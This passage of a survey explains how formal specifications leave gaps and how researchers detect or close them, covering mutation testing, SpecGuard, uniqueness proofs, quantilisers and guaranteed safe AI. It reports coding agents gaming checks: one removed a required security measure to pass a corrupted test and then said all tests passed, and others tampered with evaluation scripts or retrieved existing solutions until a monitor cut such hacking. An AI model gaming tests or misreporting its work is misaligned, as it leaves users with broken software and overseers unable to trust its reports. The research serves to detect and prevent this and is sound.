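Specification mutation produced 61 survivors across all the specifications tested, including small examples with deliberate errors. Goldweber and colleagues classified 13 as false alarms because the developers had intended the extra freedom. The method also missed an obvious gap. When they ran it on a correct sorting program whose specification required only ascending order, none of the 50 mutations survived. They attribute this to extra hints in the program's proof. Even without those hints, IronSpec couldn't turn "ascending" into "a permutation of the input", because it changes one operator at a time.

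The manual work varied with the size of the system. It took one to two hours to find and confirm a fault in the file server daisy-nfsd, whose specification allowed two operations to return an error every time. Writing a full set of spec-testing proofs for QBFT took days.

### Testing with right and wrong answers

An author can test a specification before any program exists, using examples of what a program should and shouldn't return. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024), a verifier first checks that a specification accepts the correct output for each example. A script then alters the output, for instance by removing an item or adding a random one, and the verifier checks whether the specification rejects it. The specification's score is the fraction of altered outputs it rejects.

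One of Lahiri's examples is a specification for finding the items that two arrays have in common. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The specification rejects a result containing only 6, but accepts one containing only 4 or only 5. It scored 0.6, although the people who labelled the collection by hand had rated it as strong. Amaral and colleagues later flagged the same specification by changing the program.

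Lahiri's tool could check 64 of 153 specifications. Many of the others failed because the tool could not read the Dafny files properly, and some because the verifier could not prove that a correct answer satisfied a recursive definition. Scores usually agreed with the human labels. Some disagreements came from mistakes in the examples, such as one that gave the cube of 5 as 25, so a failed test may mean that the example is wrong.

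*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) applies a similar method to Lean, testing many random outputs as well as altered ones. Like the two-witness check for circuits, it assumes that each input has only one correct output. On Verina, the method found 13 specification faults in 9 minutes. Using an AI prover to compare the reference specifications with newly generated ones took about eight hours and helped raise the total to 16 faults among 189 specifications.

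Testing alone found faults in 18 of the 161 Lean programming problems in CLEVER. In 16 of them, the postcondition was too weak. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that CLEVER requires a Lean proof that a model's specification is equivalent to the reference. A model that writes the intended specification therefore fails wherever the reference is too weak.

Tests can miss a specification's faults in edge cases. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* describes a system in which a language model writes both the specification and the examples for testing it. On 188 Verina problems, three of the resulting specifications were wrong in edge cases that none of the examples covered, so they passed every test.

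### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

AI coding agents usually receive a description of a task and a set of tests. If a test contradicts the description, the agent can pass it only by doing something the user did not want. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent that removed a security measure to pass a corrupted test, even though the task had explicitly asked it to preserve that measure. The agent then reported that all tests passed.

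SpecGuard looks for these contradictions before the agent starts work:

1. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests. It writes a Lean function that computes the intended output.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
3. A third agent writes a *connector*, which gives the function the inputs from the tests and compares its outputs with the ones the tests demand.
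4. Lean checks a proof that the function fails at least one test.

One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The task description requires four-digit years, so year 1 should appear as "0001". A corrupted test checks for "001" instead. The Lean function returns "0001", so any program that agrees with the function fails the test.

Lean does the proof automatically, since it is only a calculation. The difficult part is making the function, the translated tests and the connector match their sources. The function also gives exactly one output for each input, even if the description allows several. For example, if the task is to sort customer orders by city and two orders are from Leeds, the function has to put one of them first. A test that expects the other one first would look like a contradiction, although a program could satisfy both the description and the test.

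Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated SpecGuard on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in Python projects. They altered the tests to contradict the descriptions. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge each task five times and took the majority verdict. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Conflict detected | Conflict proved in Lean | Conflict missed | Inconclusive | False alarms on unaltered tasks |
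|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard with Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard with Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 60.2 | none | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

With the same model, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer contradictory tasks because it returned "inconclusive" on about a third of all tasks, whereas the judge always returned a verdict. The inconclusive results help only if someone acts on them. Holding back every task that SpecGuard does not clear stops about 92% of the contradictory tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

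Anyone can also recheck the proofs without trusting the model that wrote them. However, a manual audit of 60 proved conflicts classified 52 as faithful to the task, 2 as weak and 6 as spurious. The 52 included all 30 from the two Claude models.

One proof reached the correct verdict without using the result that the test demanded, so the same proof would have worked whatever result the test demanded. Every proof in the audit came from a task with a known contradiction. The audit therefore shows how often correct verdicts were reached for good reasons, but not how often a user should believe a new verdict.

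In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned something the description never mentioned. The right answer for these is "inconclusive", but SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conflict in 32% of its attempts on them. These proofs count as successes because the tests had been altered, but the model must have inferred the missing requirement from the code or supplied it itself.

Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real contradictions from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol proved eight of them and detected a ninth by running the Lean function. It wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other twelve. The collection contained no sound tasks, so it does not show how often SpecGuard would raise false alarms in practice.

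SpecGuard finds contradictions but not omissions. For example, if the tests for a sorting program check only for ascending order, a correct program passes them, so there is no conflict to detect.

### What each method assumes about intent

| Method | What it relies on as evidence of intent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity detection | Every part of the formula should matter. | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
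| Program mutation | The current program behaves as intended. | A bug that the specification also permits |
| Program mutation with tests | The tests check what the author cares about. | An omission that the tests share |
| Specification mutation | The current program behaves as intended. | A requirement unlike anything in the specification |
| Right and wrong answers | The examples are correct and cover the important cases. | A mistake in a case without an example |
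| SpecGuard | The task description is correct. | Anything that both the description and the tests leave open |

Apart from vacuity detection, these methods work best when the evidence comes from someone who did not make the same mistake as the specification's author. Ji and Xu rely on this, arguing that separate teams writing the specification, the program and the tests are unlikely to overlook the same thing.

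That argument is weaker when one language model writes all three, as happened in each of Biyani and Dvijotham's runs. SpecGuard hides the tests from the agent that writes the Lean function, so a corrupted test cannot influence that agent. But if the model misreads a technical term the same way in both the description and the tests, its translations will agree and SpecGuard may clear the task.

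## How can a specification be written to leave less to exploit?

Testing a finished specification against a program or a list of examples finds only the gaps that the program or examples happen to involve. An author can remove other gaps while writing the specification by trying to prove simple claims about it. When a proof fails, the step where it fails often points to the missing requirement.

### Proving that only one answer is allowed

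A contract determines its answer if any two outputs that it permits for the same input are equal. In symbols, for every input x that satisfies the precondition and all outputs y and y′,

Post(x, y) ∧ Post(x, y′) → y = y′.

The two-witness check for circuits looks for violations of this condition, and for ordinary programs a verifier can prove that the condition holds. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) uses a short test procedure that calls a program twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny checks each call using only the called program's contract, not its code, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract alone forces the results to be equal.

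Consider again the specification for sorting customer orders by city, which requires the output to be in ascending order of city and a permutation of the input. Suppose that y and y′ both satisfy it. An attempt to prove y = y′ gets stuck when two orders come from Leeds, because y may list them one way round and y′ the other. The author now has to decide whether their order matters. If it does, the missing requirement is stability:

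For every city c, the list of orders from c in the output equals the list of orders from c in the input.

With this addition the proof succeeds. Ascending order groups the orders by city and arranges the cities alphabetically. Stability fixes the sequence within each group, so y and y′ must be the same list. The proof never uses the permutation requirement, and the author can now delete it, because no order can be missing or duplicated if the orders from every city match the input.

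Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 Dafny procedures from two benchmarks. They proved that 587 of the specifications allow only one answer. For each of the other 3,323, they found a second program that meets the same specification but gives a different answer on some input. One task was to count the rungs that someone must add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given length. Its specification required only a non-negative result. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also verifies.

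A benchmark labelled 359 of its single-procedure specifications as strong because a language model had written them to be complete, yet 252 of them (70%) allowed more than one answer. The rate may be lower among everything the model wrote, because the sample excluded specifications whose programs Dafny couldn't verify, and complete specifications are often the hardest to verify. Human reviewers' labels were more reliable. Of about 185 specifications that they had labelled strong, 19 (10%) allowed more than one answer.

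Proofs that work automatically take a median of 2.6 seconds. For 72 of the 587, Dafny needed extra help. For example, it doesn't always infer by itself that two sequences with the same item at every position are the same sequence. Silva and colleagues also found a specification that permitted exactly one answer for each input, but not the answer the task described.

### Proving that the specification can be met

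A uniqueness proof also succeeds for a contract that nothing can satisfy, since there are never two permitted outputs to compare. Whoever writes the contract therefore needs to show that some input satisfies the precondition and that every such input has a permitted output. An example input and a program verified against the contract are enough. Silva and colleagues also add the claim "false" to the end of their test procedure. If Dafny proves it, the assumptions contradict each other, but a failed proof doesn't rule out an impossible precondition, so an example input is better evidence.

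A few tasks require a program that nobody can supply. One problem in the Lean benchmark CLEVER is to compute the nth prime Fibonacci number. If the Fibonacci sequence contains only finitely many primes, no correct answer exists for large n. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *CLEVER* that nobody had proved that it contains infinitely many. A specification for a controller should also require a strategy that leaves the environment able to meet the assumptions made about it, as non-conflicting synthesis does.

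Definitions need the same treatment before anything depends on them. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, an audit of CLEVER by AI agents, found faults in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors accepted all the findings. In 48 of the 80, the mistake was in how the author had expressed the idea in Lean. The most common pattern, in 15 problems, was "and" in place of "if … then". For example, someone who wants to say that all n items of a list are positive might write

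`∀ i, i < n ∧ 0 < list[i]!`

which claims, among other things, that every natural number is less than n. No list satisfies this. The correct version has `→` in place of `∧`.

Trying to prove that the list 1, 2 meets the definition would expose this mistake within minutes, because the attempt would fail. An attempt to prove that 1 + x + x² has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition in *Formal Conjectures*. For each definition, it helps to prove that an example that should meet it does, that an example that should not meet it does not, and that any edge cases, such as the empty list, are handled as intended. *AuXSpec* (2026) has language models write postconditions and tells them to avoid operations that return junk values, such as Lean's function for the size of a set, which returns 0 for infinite sets.

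### Definitions instead of axioms

An ordinary definition is safer than an axiom because it cannot contradict what the author has already assumed. Suppose an author defines `double(n)` as `n + n`. Replacing `double(n)` with `n + n` throughout a proof gives a proof that does not need the definition. So any theorem whose statement does not mention `double` was already provable without the definition. Logicians call such an addition a *conservative extension*. The statement `False` does not mention `double`, so the definition cannot make it provable unless it already was.

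Recursive definitions need an extra check because they mention the name they define. Lean normally accepts one only with a proof that the recursion ends. It would reject Leavens and Wing's rule, applied to the integers, that zero(k) is 0 if k = 0 and otherwise the smaller of k and zero(k − 1), because computing zero(−1) requires zero(−2), then zero(−3), and never stops. Adding the rule as an axiom causes a contradiction, because zero(−1) would have to be at most −1, at most −2 and so on, and no integer is that small.

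A definition fixes a value, but the author may prefer to leave that value open. For example, `bufSize` could be any whole number from 1 to 1024. The author can first prove that such a number exists and then use Lean's standard axiom of choice to define `bufSize` as an arbitrary one. The definition adds no new assumption, and no theorem can depend on which number `bufSize` is.

Some axioms cannot be replaced this way. An axiom describing a processor's multiplication instruction, such as the incorrect one in libcrux, is a claim about hardware, so someone has to test it against the hardware.

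### Writing the specification twice

Two people who write a specification separately are unlikely to leave the same gap by accident. If they then try to prove their versions equivalent, a failed proof shows where the versions differ. CLEVER tests AI models this way and hides the reference specification from the model until it has written its own.

This worked badly as a way to score models. In its first run, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 59 of its 161 specifications equivalent to the reference, ran out of time on 4, and reported a disagreement on the other 98. By its own account, the reference was wrong in 67 of those 98, including one where both versions were wrong. In another 22, both versions were defensible readings of the English. The final list of these ambiguous cases contained 13 problems, and the readings most often differed over inputs at the edge of what the task covers.

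An author does this exercise to expose those disagreements, which are hard to find by other means. When the agents instead tried to write a program and prove that it met the reference, they noticed only about half of the faulty references. For most of the rest, at least one agent proved a program correct against the faulty reference.

An equivalence proof can still mislead. CLEVER requires a proof that a program meets one specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the other on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, this holds however different the two are. A verified program for each specification would rule out this case. In another problem, both specifications relied on the same faulty helper definition, so the proof succeeded and the fault remained.

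Zeng and colleagues describe a coding agent that checks its specification against its program instead of against another specification. Dafny first proves that the program meets the specification, then that the specification permits no other result. A language model translates the specification back into English, and the user confirms that the translation describes what they wanted. In the sorted array example, requiring only that the result lie between −1 and the last position would fail the second proof, because any position would be allowed. Requiring "a position where the item occurs, or −1 if it is absent" also fails if the array may contain repeats, since the array 3, 3 has two correct positions for 3. The user then has to say which position they want.

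The user's confirmation is only as reliable as the translation, and a model may write what the user expects instead of what the formula means. In the experiments, Claude also played the role of the user. Users may find it easier to judge a concrete input with two permitted outputs than a paragraph of English.

The second description can also be a program. Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may access what. Its developers wrote a simple evaluator in Lean and a fast one in Rust. They prove properties of the Lean version, for example that a rule forbidding access always overrides one permitting it. They test the Rust version rather than proving it correct, by running both on large numbers of random rules and requests and investigating every difference in their results.

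The rounding error in libcrux's specification shows roughly how well random comparison works. For d = 11, the wrong formula is right on 1,408 of 2,048 inputs, so testing one random input misses the error 69% of the time, but testing ten misses it only about 2% of the time. Random comparison would almost certainly miss an error that affects one input in 2⁶⁴, or any mistake that both programs share.

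### Secrecy as a property of all runs together

The uniqueness proof compares two runs of the same program, and secrecy requires a similar comparison. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a system as the set of its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, so whether a run is acceptable can depend on which other runs are possible.

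"The possible outputs do not depend on the secret" is a hyperproperty, and the refinement paradox is that a valid refinement can violate it. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement always preserves a hyperproperty exactly when the hyperproperty is *subset-closed*, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies it, so does every subset.

*Observational determinism* is a secrecy rule of this kind. It requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. If every pair of runs passes, removing some runs cannot create a pair that fails. The specification "output any bit" breaks this rule, because two runs that start alike can output different bits. The author must decide the output before development begins, for instance by setting it to 0, and no later refinement can then make it depend on the secret.

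To prove that a program's public outputs don't depend on its secrets, a developer can join two copies of the program, with separate names for their variables. Both copies receive the same public inputs, but their secrets may differ. The verifier then has to show that the public outputs match. Clarkson and Schneider extend this method to rules whose violations can always be shown with at most k runs, using k copies.

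A secrecy rule has to cover everything an outsider can observe. If it leaves out running time, a program can satisfy the rule even though its delays reveal the secret. The rule can also be too strict. A login program has to reveal whether a password was right, so the specification's author must write an exception for that one bit. Observational determinism also forbids harmless visible choices, such as which of two waiting tasks runs first. Looser rules allow these choices, but many are not subset-closed, so developers have to prove secrecy again after each refinement.

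Hyperproperties are also useful outside security. Suppose a service must respond within 1 second on average over all its possible runs. If it has two possible runs, which take 0.1 and 1.5 seconds, the average is 0.8 seconds. An implementation that keeps only the slower run is a valid refinement of that set of runs, but its average is 1.5 seconds, which exceeds the limit.

### Separating the author from the system under test

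A good specification gives no protection if the system that has to satisfy it can also edit it. Silva and colleagues let anyone, including an AI agent, submit a proof about a specification. Their checker generates a fresh copy of the file from the original source, empties the parts of the submission that the submitter was allowed to fill in, and compares the two byte by byte. It then rejects unproved assumptions and runs Dafny again. A submitter's mistake can cause a valid result to be rejected, but an invalid one can be accepted only if the checker or Dafny is also wrong.

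CLEVER similarly checks a model's program against the human-written reference, even when the model has written its own specification. Each reference took a person about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review, or more than 100 hours in total for 161 small problems. The audit still found faults in half of them. Separate authorship stops a system from choosing a convenient specification, but it does not ensure that the specification is correct.

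### When a specification settles too much

An author who has been caught out by a weak specification may overcorrect and specify too much. This error, *overspecification*, rejects programs that would have served just as well. For example, requiring a stable sort needlessly rules out the usual form of quicksort if nobody cares how the Leeds orders are arranged.

The author can adapt the uniqueness proof to avoid this by proving that any two permitted outputs list the same cities in the same sequence, rather than that the outputs are equal. This weaker claim holds without stability. The proof confirms that only the order of records with equal keys is left open, and it shows later readers that the author left it open on purpose.

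A specification can also include too much by spelling out the calculation. One CLEVER problem asks whether a list is a palindrome with a sum of at most w. Thakur and colleagues first wrote this as a formula that Lean could evaluate. GPT-4o copied the formula into its program, which made the proof trivial. When they rewrote the condition as separate implications, GPT-4o had to write a real test for the list, and its proof of that program failed. *AuXSpec* has a similar rule that a postcondition should describe what distinguishes the correct result instead of giving an equation that computes it. For a shortest route, the postcondition should state that the result is a route and that no other route is shorter.

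Benchmark designers avoid such formulas because copying doesn't measure skill. Someone who just needs the program should care because, if the program copies the specification, the proof compares a formula with itself, and any mistake in the formula goes straight into the program. Sometimes there is no alternative to such a formula. Thakur and colleagues left out a problem about the MD5 checksum partly because its specification would have to describe the exact computation.

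### Limiting the search

Nobody can write a complete postcondition for an aim as broad as a recommender system keeping its users' community healthy, but a designer can still limit how hard the system searches for a high score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantiliser* for this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution* D, which might give each action the probability that a person would choose it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to D.

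The limit on harm follows from one observation, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser picks action a. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q and reduces the others to 0, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

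Now let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which is never negative and which the score may ignore completely. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

Suppose D makes every program equally likely and the score favours short ones. Then the earlier example of 1,000 programs, in which the 10 shortest are unintended, reaches this limit exactly.

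| Fraction q | Programs to choose from | Chance of an unintended program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100% |

A smaller q gives shorter programs and a weaker guarantee. According to MIRI, no other method that limits expected harm in this way achieves a better expected score.

The bound assumes that c is never negative. If half of the actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, the base distribution does no net harm on average. But if the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantiliser with q = ½ would always choose from it. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

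Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster requires a particular action at each of three steps, and a person takes each action with probability 1%. The chance of disaster is one in a million. With q = 0.1 at every step, each probability can rise to 10%, and the chance of disaster can rise to one in a thousand, which is 1,000 times higher instead of 10 times.

Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the true goal. In all three, a system trained to maximise the score exploited it and did worse on the true goal than the quantilisers. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilisers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. With five runs per method, these results are modest support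 at best.

*MONA* (2025) objects that designers will struggle to choose q and the base distribution. Learning the distribution from people's behaviour creates another problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related method that keeps a system close to a learned imitation of trusted people. In unfamiliar situations, a cautious imitator gives some probability to actions those people would never take, because it has no evidence to rule them out. If it gives such an action a probability of 0.1%, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 could choose it every time. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version is too demanding to compute.

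Other ways of softening a search have had limited success. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models, replacing the rule of always taking the highest-scoring candidate with a random choice that favours high scores. This helped modestly, but no single setting was best on both measures for every type of scoring error.

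All these limits work only if the designer controls the search. A cheating prover in Zcash chooses the witness and has no reason to choose it at random, so the designer still has to find and restore any equation missing from the circuit.

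## Can every gap be closed?

Limiting a search reduces the harm a gap can do but does not close the gap. Researchers disagree about whether authors could close every gap, but they broadly accept that no proof can show that a specification matches an intent nobody has written down.

A proof relates one formal object to another. Suppose a shop owner wants orders sorted "the sensible way", and a programmer writes a specification S. To prove that S captures the owner's intent, the programmer needs a formal statement T of that intent to compare it with. But somebody has to write T, and T may be wrong too. Proving T right would take a third statement, which could also be wrong, and so on. Eventually a person has to read a statement, or look at an example, and judge whether it is what they wanted.

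*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) separates four mismatches between what people want and what software does in use. Verification can remove only the second.

| Mismatch between | What can help |
|---|---|
| What people want and what the specification requires | A person reviews and approves the specification. |
| The specification and the program | Verification |
| The specification and the checks that someone runs | The program's builder does not see the checks. |
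| The assumed environment and the real one | Developers observe the running system and revise the specification. |

For agents that act on a user's behalf, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) recommends reporting a pass or fail for the formal rules and a separate estimate of how well the action matches the user's intent. A shopping agent might prove that it spent less than £100, but it can only estimate whether the user wanted that particular coat.

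### From a short theorem to "cause no harm"

Such an estimate can still be very reliable. The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before anyone formalised it. A wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have broken other theorems in the library. Mathematicians make mistakes in formal statements, as the 291 corrections in *Formal Conjectures* show, but once someone points out a mistake, experts can usually agree on what the statement should have been.

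Agreeing on what counts as harm is much harder. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on that person's circumstances and much else, so the specification needs a very detailed model of the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful avoids the need for such a model, but requires a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. People also disagree about borderline cases, so there may be no single intent for the specification to match.

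Harm can be defined by comparing an outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), a research programme's statement of its aims, gives a limit on this kind of harm as an example of a specification. But suppose a machine supplies insulin to a patient who would die without it. If it supplies far too little and leaves the patient gravely ill, the patient is still better off than if it had done nothing. The specification's author could compare the outcome with competent care instead, but would then have to define competent care.

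### Does patching converge?

An author who cannot fully state what they intend might forbid each bad behaviour as it appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that this is likely to fail. Suppose an optimiser ranks option X highest, and the author adds a penalty meant to exclude everything like X. The next-best option may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty, because the penalty does not remove whatever made X score well.

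The sorting example shows this happening. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those above it.

| Requirement added | An output still allowed for 3, 2, 3, 2 |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order. | The empty list |
| It has as many items as the input. | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Every item in the output is in the input. | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Every item in the input is in the output. | 2, 3, 3, 3 |
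| Each item occurs equally often in both. | 2, 2, 3, 3 |

A wrong answer can still satisfy the specification after each of the first four requirements is added. The fifth rules out the remaining wrong answers, because each list of numbers then has only one valid output.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore assumes that the score keeps favouring unintended options, that there are many of them, and that the optimiser can find them. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, only 10 were unintended, so ten patches would remove them all. Yudkowsky's own example is an AI told to produce human happiness, which it could do in countless unwanted ways. An author who blocks these one at a time may notice each only after something has gone wrong.

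In practice, patching has ended where someone could prove a claim about all the remaining options, as Cremers and colleagues did for WPA2 after the first repairs failed. Ammann reports that verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. An attack through something outside the model could still lead to another round of patching.

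### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs of this kind for AI systems that act in the physical world. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it fails.

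The AI system does not act on the world directly, because the verifier must first approve its outputs.

The world model can specify a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe under all of them. Suppose a warehouse robot can stop within one second, and the model allows for people walking in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within its stopping distance plus 3 metres, it will stop before anyone reaches it, whichever way they walk.

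A *sound overapproximation* is a model that includes everything that can really happen and perhaps more. It is hard to make one broad enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful. For example, a robot's safety proof might assume that people move at no more than 3 metres per second. Someone on a bicycle can exceed that limit, but if the author raises it too far, the robot can never move, because no movement can be proved safe.

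Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. The value of ε must also hold for the plans the system chooses. A system that searches for high-scoring plans may tend to select those that score well because the model is wrong about them, so an error rate measured on ordinary behaviour could be much too low.

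People can write safety specifications by hand for limited properties, or audit rules that an AI system has written. A logical formula can also use terms such as "pedestrian" whose meaning a neural network has learned. Learning the whole specification from human behaviour is harder, because most kinds of data fit many reward functions, no matter how much data there is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the safety of a whole system where its parts are hard to specify. For a self-driving car, "do not collide" is easier to define than the correct label for every object in an image. They also expect AI systems to help find cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

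They require that a system can satisfy the specification completely, so that optimisation can stop when it does. This helps only if nothing else, such as cost, ranks the systems that pass.

### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs apply to simplified models, not to the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the original proposal, quotes the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee about the design of its onboard software, but not about the landing or faults in the computer's transistors. Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé answers that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a good enough model.

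The disagreement is sharpest over DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that refuses to make any sequence that could help someone produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply is that, to show a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that none lets the virus in. This would not require simulating a whole human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

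The test is easier partly because it covers much less than the original specification. It doesn't cover toxic chemicals, and a virus that destroys crops could pass it.

The reply to critics also narrows its focus to well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains. It does not present the approach as promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. In these well-understood domains, the verifier may only need to show that the main controller never leaves the states from which a simpler backup controller can restore safety, although someone still has to define which states are safe.

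An AI system might also hide something dangerous in a solution that passes the check. The reply proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system can then only give that solution or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. For the many useful tasks that have more than one acceptable solution, the reply suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

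These concessions did not satisfy some commenters on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Another asked how anyone could build one for human psychology. That question matters even for a power grid if its operators read the AI system's recommendations and decide whether to follow them.

### What the British programme has produced

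The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a programme based on this approach in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million.

The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the work because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. According to Ammann, who has since become director, this freed £18 million, which went to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA later cancelled its next round of funding for physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity.

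By mid-2026, the programme's open-source toolkit was still in development. In one project, a team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled the processes mathematically. That is useful preparation, but far from an AI system that runs physical infrastructure with a proven guarantee. ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, so they do not show that the critics were right about physical systems. But because of the changes, the programme, which ends in 2027, will test the most disputed claim less thoroughly than planned.

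The programme's move to software also brings it closer to an area where critics and supporters largely agree. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

### Asking the user

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, places tests and formal specifications on one scale of precision. Single tests are at one end, followed by conditions that a program checks as it runs, then contracts that a verifier proves for every input. At the other end are specialised languages whose descriptions are complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from them. An author can choose as much precision as the task warrants, which matters because, according to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

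Since only the user can say whether a specification is right, Lahiri wants tools to ask users questions that are easy to answer. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, keeping only the numbers that were never repeated. The tool TiCoder generates several programs, finds an input for which their results differ, and asks the user about a possible result. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%.

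This works because people can often recognise a right answer before they can state the rule behind it. But if all the programs make the same mistake, their outputs won't differ on it, so TiCoder won't ask about it.

Lahiri also gives a postcondition for the second reading. It requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input be in the result. For the example, this permits the result 1, 1, 3, 4, which repeats 1.

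### Verifiers that keep changing

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) is more pessimistic about finding a specification that stays good enough. The team argues that a verifier for training coding agents should be easy to run at scale, faithful to the user's intent and hard to exploit, and that most existing methods meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of the intent. Language models that judge the code capture more of the intent but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow. The team concludes that no fixed reward remains effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving the verifier too.

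Its experiments give this view some support. The team had removed future fixes from the project histories that agents could read and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but agents still looked for shortcuts. They succeeded 72% of the time when they retrieved an existing solution and 41% when they tampered with the evaluation scripts, compared with 60% overall. This is what we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument if the team had blocked one route better than the other, although tampering may also have succeeded less often because agents tried it on harder tasks.

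The same experiments show that patching can work well. After the team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour, the rate of successes that involved hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of clean successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, an exploit of a kind nobody recognised could still count as a clean success.

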